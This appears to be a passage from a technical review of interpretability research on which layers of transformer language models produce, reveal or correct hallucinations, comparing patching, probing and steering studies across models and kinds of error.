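When researchers removed one attention sublayer's contribution by replacing its output with its output from another prompt, later sublayers compensated in two ways. A later attention sublayer often increased its support for the answer, as layer 20 did in examples that include replacing attention in layer 18. Late feed-forward sublayers, which often push against the top answer in the intact model, pushed against it less after the removal. Together, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the response was strongest. At layer 23, the size of the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response.

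Removing a layer that favors a wrong answer can fail to correct the error because later layers can compensate. Suppose a middle layer adds 2.0 to a wrong answer's lead over the right one, and the final lead is 1.0. Without compensation, removing the layer would put the right answer ahead. But if later layers restore 70% of the loss, the lead falls by only 0.6, to 0.4, and the model still hallucinates. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect. They studied prompts that the model can answer correctly, so how strongly later layers would compensate when the answer is wrong is still an open question.

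A related kind of compensation happens without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, layers tend to undo part of what the previous layer added. The affected layers are mostly in the first two thirds of the model, and the average cosine similarity between their neighbouring contributions is about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern.

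The team then scaled one layer's contribution before it reached the next. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the same direction, which resembles the compensation McGrath and colleagues saw. The team cautions that such extreme scaling creates states that do not occur in normal use, and that the response to removal may come from a separate mechanism.

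For steering, this means that pushes of the same size can have very different effects depending on their direction. Patrawala and colleagues found that a correcting layer cancels small changes in its input almost completely in some directions and amplifies them by about half in others. An attempt to steer at some layer may therefore fail more because of the direction than because of the layer. The finding is also a problem for DeLask, which treats a layer that reverses its predecessor's change as a likely source of error, although the two methods measure reversal differently.

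### How the choice of method changes the map

Patching can also point to different layers depending on how the experimenter disturbs the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, traced facts in the 48-layer version of GPT-2 either by adding random noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, or by swapping it for a similar subject. The effect of restoring feed-forward outputs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. For some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, however, swaps gave the sharper peak.

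They suspect that noise produces input vectors unlike any the model was trained on, so some components stop working normally. Their clearest example comes from a smaller GPT-2 model completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had found that one attention head in the first layer helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice. With noise, the patching results suggested that this head makes the answer worse. The noise reaches the head directly and largely removes its usual attention pattern. Yu and colleagues used this sort of noise in the runs that gave them evidence for two kinds of recall failure.

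How large a component's effect appears also depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose only two answers are possible, and restoring a component raises the right answer's logit by 3 relative to the wrong one's. If the right answer starts 6 behind, its probability rises from 0.002 to 0.05. If it starts 1 behind, the same change raises its probability from 0.27 to 0.88. Probability can also hide components that make the right answer less likely, because a probability already close to zero can barely fall. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped subjects and logit differences for these reasons.

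They also found that restoring several neighbouring layers together gives a sharper peak than restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects. With a window of five layers, a peak at layer 16 comes from restoring layers 14 to 18 together, so it doesn't show that layer 16 matters most by itself.

### The best of 32 layers

When researchers test several layers, the best one can look useful by chance, as may have happened in Li, Chi and colleagues' attention tests. This is more likely when they try every layer. In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, tested on 400 questions, damping any one layer changes whether about 40 answers are right. Each change is as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, so no layer has any real effect on accuracy.

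For each layer, the net number of corrected answers then has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 questions, which is 1.6 percentage points. If the layers' results are independent, the best of the 32 will on average appear to correct 13 more answers than it spoils, a gain of 3.3 points. If each layer is tested separately with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one useless layer passes is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. To keep that chance at about 5%, a layer would have to gain about 4.7 points to pass.

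In real sweeps, neighbouring layers often have similar effects, which reduces the number of independent tries. But researchers usually also vary the strength of the intervention, which increases it. In this example, with five strengths per layer and independent results, the best useless setting would appear to gain about 4.2 points.

The winning layer will usually look plausible, whichever one it is. A researcher can justify layer 5 by citing the early feed-forward sublayers that gather information about the subject, layer 15 by noting that probes tend to do well there, and layer 28 by noting that the answer takes its final form in late layers. Testing the chosen layer on a second set of 400 questions is a much better check than plausibility. In this example, its expected gain on new questions is zero.

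### What would support a claim about a layer

A convincing test would repeat the intervention at randomly chosen layers under equally favorable conditions. For steering, this means adding vectors of the same size relative to the hidden state, and estimating or training the direction with equal care at each layer. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, whether the probed heads seemed better than others depended on the quality of the direction.

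Patching should also work in both directions, correcting failing runs and making successful ones fail. But swaps in Akarlar's trajectory study worked in both directions without singling out a layer, so the test also needs a control with vectors from unrelated prompts.

Researchers should choose the layer, direction and strength on one set of questions and measure the reported gain on another. Halawi and colleagues' experiment on false examples comes close to this standard, because they chose the attention heads on a toy task and tested them on other datasets.

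The strictest test would compare hallucinations that the locating method assigns to different layers. Suppose the method assigns one group of hallucinations to layer 10 and another to layer 20, and researchers then try to correct each group at both layers. The invented percentages below show two possible outcomes.

| | Errors assigned to layer 10 | Errors assigned to layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A: corrected at layer 10 | 60% | 60% |
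| Outcome A: corrected at layer 20 | 30% | 30% |
| Outcome B: corrected at layer 10 | 60% | 30% |
| Outcome B: corrected at layer 20 | 30% | 60% |

In outcome A, layer 10 is the better place to intervene, but the location assigned to an error doesn't help decide where to correct it. Hase and colleagues found something close to this for stored facts. Only outcome B would show that the method finds something about each error that matters for correcting it. Yu and colleagues' enrichment and extraction errors would suit such a test, but the team trained the same layers for both types.

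How much of this evidence a researcher needs depends on the purpose. A researcher who only wants to reduce errors can try a correction at every layer and confirm on new questions that the best one works, without knowing where the errors began. Monitoring a model's truthfulness through a few heads requires much more evidence. Wang and Veitch point out that those heads would have to be unique, or at least necessary, because otherwise a change elsewhere could make the model untruthful without the monitor detecting it.

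## Whether the location is the same across models and kinds of error

A layer that works well for detecting or correcting errors in one model is useful for other models and kinds of error only if the same depth matters there. Published studies locate hallucinations at depths ranging from the second layer to almost the last. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models or errors, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things.

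### The reported layers side by side

The next table lists the main results, and its last column shows whether each study found where an observer can read the error, where the model produces it, or where an intervention corrects it. Two of the studies concern errors other than wrongly recalled facts. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examines answers that should follow retrieved documents, and *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) examines commands that a model sends to other software.

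| Study | Model | Kind of error | Method | Layers as numbered in the paper | Relative depth | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamba and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | questions with names, numbers or negations | attention variance | 2–4 | 0.05–0.15 | none |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | answers about unfamiliar subjects | sparse autoencoder | about 9 of 26 | 0.35 | read |
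| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | wrong answers to questions | ICR score | 11 of 28 | 0.43 | read |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | supplied false answers | linear probe | 14 of 32, 16 of 32, 18 of 28 | 0.44, 0.50, 0.64 | read |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B | the model's own wrong answers | trained detector | 14 of 32, 20 of 28, 28 of 35 | 0.44, 0.71, 0.80 | read |
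| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b | supplied false statements | probe | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | read |
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b | the model's own false statements | probe | 28 of 32 | 0.88 | read |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3-70B | supplied false answers | probe | 64–68 of 80 | 0.80–0.85 | read |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | wrong year, wrong DOI in a citation | probe | 2 of 64, 48 of 64 | 0.03, 0.75 | read |
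| Akarlar | Qwen2.5-1.5B | six kinds of prompt | prediction from the prompt's hidden state | 15 of 28 | 0.57 | read |
| Akarlar | Qwen2.5-1.5B | prompts with mixed results | false state patched into a correct run | 20 of 28 | 0.75 | produced |
| Akarlar | Qwen2.5-1.5B | prompts with mixed results | correct state patched into a false run | 24 of 28 | 0.89 | corrected |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Pythia, GPT-J | wrongly recalled facts | patching with noise | early feed-forward, upper attention | two regions | produced |
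| Yu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | wrongly recalled facts | additional training loss | 20–25 of 32 | 0.63–0.78 | corrected |
| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-J | copied false examples | removing late layers | last 12 of 28 | 0.61–1.00 | produced |
| Li, You and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | wrong answers to questions | damping layers | 16 of 32 upwards | 0.50 upwards | corrected |
| Wang and Veitch | Alpaca | common misconceptions | trained shifts of attention heads | no special heads | none | corrected |
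| Sun and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | claims a supplied text doesn't support | logit lens, amplifying sublayers | later feed-forward | upper layers | read, partly produced |
| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | Qwen3-4B | invented details in tool calls | patching a critic | 32 of 36 | 0.92 | read, by the critic |

The papers number their layers differently. Lamba and colleagues and Lee and colleagues count from 1. Akarlar, Zhang and colleagues, and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh count from 0, so their layer 11 is the twelfth, and the relative depths in the table account for this. Bhatnagar and colleagues also start at 0, but they plot 29 positions for the 28-layer Qwen model, so position 0 is presumably the input vector and their layer 20 is the twentieth. They list 35 layers for Gemma-3-4B, probably because they count the input vector there too, while Cavus and colleagues list 34. Using 34 would move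 the model's best layer from a relative depth of 0.80 to 0.82. An error of one layer changes the relative depth by less than 0.04 in all of these models, so numbering can't explain the spread.

### Which differences are real

The peak in attention variance at layers 2 to 4 doesn't conflict with the rest of the table, because variance measured over right and wrong answers together doesn't show where errors arise. Lamba and colleagues report that the variance follows a similar course across the layers of different models, with correlations above 0.8, and interpret this as a structural property of transformers. But a peak in the same early layers of models with 26, 32 and 42 layers could just as well come from ordinary processing of the input. The models also differ after that peak, with variance rising again in layers 10 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B but only after layer 24 in Llama-2-7B.

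The difference between Llama and Qwen is better supported. In three studies, including Aiersilan's, the best layer for a probe is earlier in Llama models than in Qwen2.5-7B. Agarwal's patching experiments suggest that Qwen models move information about the subject to the end of the prompt later than Llama models do. This delay may explain the difference, but no study has tested whether it does.

Within one model, a fixed layer can work on several datasets of factual questions. Bhatnagar and colleagues used layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B in every test, training a detector on one of four question sets and testing it on the other three. Most AUROC scores were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer. These scores are much better than the transfer results of Orgad and colleagues. Bhatnagar and colleagues say their detector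 mainly recognises missing knowledge, which may look similar inside the model whatever the question set.

Even within one model, the best layer for detecting hallucinations depends on the signal used. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ICR score works best at 0.43 of the model's depth, and probes on the hidden state work best at 0.64 to 0.71. The two can peak at different depths because the ICR score describes what a layer adds, while a probe can also use what earlier layers have added.

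The kind of error seems to matter too. The best layer for OPT moves from 0.63 to 0.88 of the depth when OPT wrote the statements itself, and the best layer for citations moves from 0.03 to 0.75 when the target is the DOI instead of the year. Each comparison uses the same model and type of probe, so differences between models can't explain either shift. But where many layers score almost equally well, chance decides which scores highest, so the true shifts may be smaller.

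It is less clear whether the best layer moves up as models grow. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table peaks later than most of the smaller ones, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu used fixed depths for their other models, so they have no small-model curve to compare it with. Their scores are also hard to reconcile with other work. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, their version of SAPLMA reached 0.656, whereas a linear probe reached 0.937 in Lee and colleagues' tests. Since the probes are of the same basic type and their scores differ this much, the two studies' layer curves may not be comparable either.

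The differences among Akarlar's patching results are within chance, so the three results may not show a separate layer for each question in one model. The result from reading the hidden state is stronger. At the end of the prompt, before any answer, that state predicts how often the prompt leads to a hallucination, with a correlation of 0.776 at layer 15. The correlation could come partly from recognising the type of prompt. Of 22 prompts about invented things, 9 always led to a hallucination, while 13 of 14 prompts with a false premise produced both correct and false answers. False-premise prompts also tend to share a form, such as opening with "Since", which a predictor could use without detecting anything about the coming error.

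Halawi and colleagues looked for where a model copies false labels from the prompt, and Yu and colleagues looked for where it recalls facts wrongly. These are different errors, so the locations they found needn't agree. The locations where errors can be corrected differ even more, as one would expect if many places in a model can change its answer.

### Answers that should follow a supplied text

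In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a document collection and adds the results to the prompt. The model can still contradict the documents or add claims they don't support. Sun and colleagues made an early attempt to find out how this happens inside a model. They studied Llama-2-7B-chat using RAGTruth, a dataset of hand-labelled responses, and concentrated on cases where the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. They argue that later feed-forward sublayers add too much stored knowledge, while attention heads that should copy from the documents contribute too little.

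To measure the use of the documents, they took the tenth of the document tokens to which a head pays most attention. With e for the average of these tokens' final-layer hidden states and x for the final-layer state of the token being processed, the external context score is

E = cos(e, x)

averaged over the response. The score was higher for truthful responses in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. This is less evidence than 1,006 separate findings would be, because every head's score uses the same x. If truthful responses resemble the documents more closely, nearly all heads will score higher, whether or not they had any part in the copying.

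Sun and colleagues then identified copying heads from their weights by checking whether the matrix a head applies to a token's vector tends to preserve the vector's direction. Heads with a higher copying score tended to differ more between truthful and hallucinated responses, with a correlation of 0.41. The heads usually attended to the right passage even when the model hallucinated. The team therefore thinks the model more often loses the information after copying it than fails to look it up.

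For stored knowledge, they applied the logit lens just before and just after each feed-forward sublayer and took the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions:

P(ℓ) = JSD( q_before(ℓ), q_after(ℓ) )

In later layers, this parametric knowledge score was higher for hallucinated responses. But it measures how much a sublayer changes the prediction, not whether the change comes from stored knowledge. Suppose only two words are possible and the document supports one of them. If the sublayer raises that word's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is 0.10. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the score is also 0.10, even though the sublayer has made the unsupported word more likely.

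Sun and colleagues provide some causal evidence that the copying heads and the selected feed-forward sublayers matter for truthful answers. Adding noise to the heads' attention and amplifying the sublayers both made truthful responses less probable than the same changes to other heads and sublayers did. However, making a truthful response less probable doesn't necessarily produce a hallucination, and the test didn't start from false responses. Sun and colleagues also built a method that strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward sublayers, and they report that it makes LLaMA models more truthful. As with other corrections, that success alone doesn't show where the errors began. They cite DoLa as agreeing with their account of late layers, although DoLa assumes that late layers supply the right facts.

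Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, dispute the idea that strong feed-forward activity is a sign of hallucination. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, with a source number after each claim, and another model judged whether the cited document supported the claim. Unlike the fake references that Chen and colleagues studied, these sources exist, and the error is to cite the wrong one. Dassen and colleagues examined the hidden state at the source number.

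Dassen and colleagues measured feed-forward activity by the length of the vector that the sublayer adds, |m(ℓ)|, which was greater for correct citations. Correct citations also came with more attention to the first token of the prompt, though heads often attend heavily to that token even when it carries little meaning. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model uses stored knowledge to confirm what it has read. That could help it check a claim, but not choose the source number, which depends only on the document's position in the prompt.

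The two papers don't contradict each other directly. A long feed-forward vector may barely change the predicted word, and a short one may change it completely. Sun and colleagues also averaged over whole responses, while Dassen and colleagues looked only at source numbers. But the newer result does undermine any general rule that active feed-forward sublayers indicate hallucination. (Dassen and colleagues also object that the external context score covers the entire prompt, but the published formula includes only the retrieved text.)

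Another score in *FACTUM* suggests that the pattern changes with the model. It is the cosine similarity between what a layer's attention and feed-forward sublayers add, which is near 1 when the two point in the same direction. Correct citations had high values in the 3-billion-parameter model, but the best detector for the 8-billion-parameter model relied on the two sublayers adding largely unrelated information. The team attributes this difference to size, but the larger model also wrote longer reports and had fewer hallucinated citations (19% compared with 31%), and two models are too few to separate these explanations.

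Detection on RAGTruth itself remains difficult, with most methods near chance in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison.

### Tool calls by agents

An AI agent acts by sending commands, called tool calls, to other software. If a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, the agent should ask for the date, but it may make one up and book the flight. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh call such a detail ungrounded. Even a sensible guess counts as a hallucination if the user neither stated nor implied it.

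They trained a critic by adding a small set of trainable weights to a frozen copy of the agent's model. The critic processes the conversation and the tool call as the agent writes it. A special token after the call then triggers the critic to label it acceptable, wrong tool, or ungrounded, and to name the invented detail if it is ungrounded. With Qwen3-4B, the critic detected ungrounded calls with an AUROC of 0.966 on tools it hadn't seen in training, compared with 0.782 for a linear probe on the unmodified model and 0.915 for a separately trained model that read only the text.

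To find where the verdict forms, the team saved the critic's hidden state at the trigger token after an ungrounded call. They then inserted it at the same token and layer after a grounded call, which the critic would normally accept. In 96% of cases, the critic labeled the grounded call ungrounded. The effect was under 5% in layers 0 to 20 and peaked at layer 32.

This experiment locates where the critic's verdict is settled. It can't show which layer made the agent invent a date, because the agent had already finished the call and the experiment changed nothing in the agent's own processing. A strong effect near the output is also expected, because the verdict depends on the trigger token's final hidden state, and copying that state after the last layer would necessarily transfer the verdict. Agarwal's swaps at the last token of the prompt show the same pattern for correct facts. The informative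 part of the curve is the rise after layer 20, which shows roughly where information about the call begins to control the verdict.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh conclude that the critic's verdict doesn't depend on the surface text, since the text around the trigger token was still grounded. But the inserted state came from a run in which the critic processed the ungrounded call, so it may carry information from that call's text.

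The training also made grounded and ungrounded calls much easier to separate in the critic than in the original model, from about layer 15 onward. A linear probe at layer 21 scored 0.944 on the critic's hidden states, compared with 0.782 on the original model's. A layer that works well for detecting errors in the critic may therefore work poorly in the agent.

To test when the error becomes visible, the team placed the trigger token at different points in calls that turned out to be ungrounded. The critic's average probability that the call was ungrounded was 20% before the call, 16% after the tool's name, and 95% once the agent had written the name of the missing detail, such as "date". The critic can therefore flag the call before the agent fills in a value, but it doesn't predict that the agent will include the detail.

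### Long answers and reasoning models

Most layer comparisons use short answers, where it is fairly clear which words are wrong. Dassen and colleagues studied longer reports, which averaged about 780 tokens for the smaller model and 1,090 for the larger one. They expected a model to lose track of its sources as it writes, but their main results compare correct and false citations rather than early and late parts of a report. They also calculate their scores across the layers instead of looking for one location.

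Bhatnagar and colleagues tested how detection changes as an answer gets longer, using MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on which models often reason in several steps. They trained a detector on complete answers by Qwen2.5-7B and then gave it only the beginning of each new answer. The AUROC rose steadily by 4.9 percentage points as the share of the answer given to the detector grew from 5% to 100%. Wang, Cao and colleagues had found that extra text made detection worse, but their detector read only the last token, whereas this one combines many tokens.

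Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's twelve models include two of these, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The larger one is based on Llama-3.3-70B, so the probe's scores can be compared before and after that training. The inter-layer probe scored 0.915 for the original and 0.871 for the reasoning version on HaluBench, and 0.729 and 0.720 on TruthfulQA. The signal at relative depths of 0.60 to 0.85 therefore largely remains after the training.

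These probes read finished answers from the datasets, not reasoning the models had written. The result can't show whether the best layer moved, or at which step of its own reasoning a model goes wrong. An early mistake can also lead to a wrong conclusion even if every later step is valid. A probe at the final answer would then be far from the error in the text, whichever layer it read. Finding such an error would require labeling each step and measuring probe accuracy across layers separately for each one.

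### The models behind the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with published weights, because researchers need access to hidden states. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception. Most of the models with published weights have between about 1 and 70 billion parameters.

Within that range, false answers supplied to a model become easier to detect as models grow. Lee and colleagues tested 25 models from five families and found an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91 for models below 2 billion parameters and close to 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B. Bhatnagar and colleagues studied answers that the models generated themselves, using Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Detection improved with size on MMLU-Pro but changed little on WebQuestions. They expect their method to work even better on the largest models, but Lee and colleagues describe models above 400 billion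 parameters as untested.

Better detection in larger models doesn't imply that the location stays the same, and most experiments that alter whole layers used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Layers can also differ in structure. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's models, Mixtral-8x7B, is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several feed-forward networks and sends each token through only some of them. The inter-layer probe scored 0.889 for it on HaluBench, close to the average of the twelve models. But two tokens can use different feed-forward weights in the same layer, so a claim about a feed-forward sublayer would also have to specify which of its networks were active.
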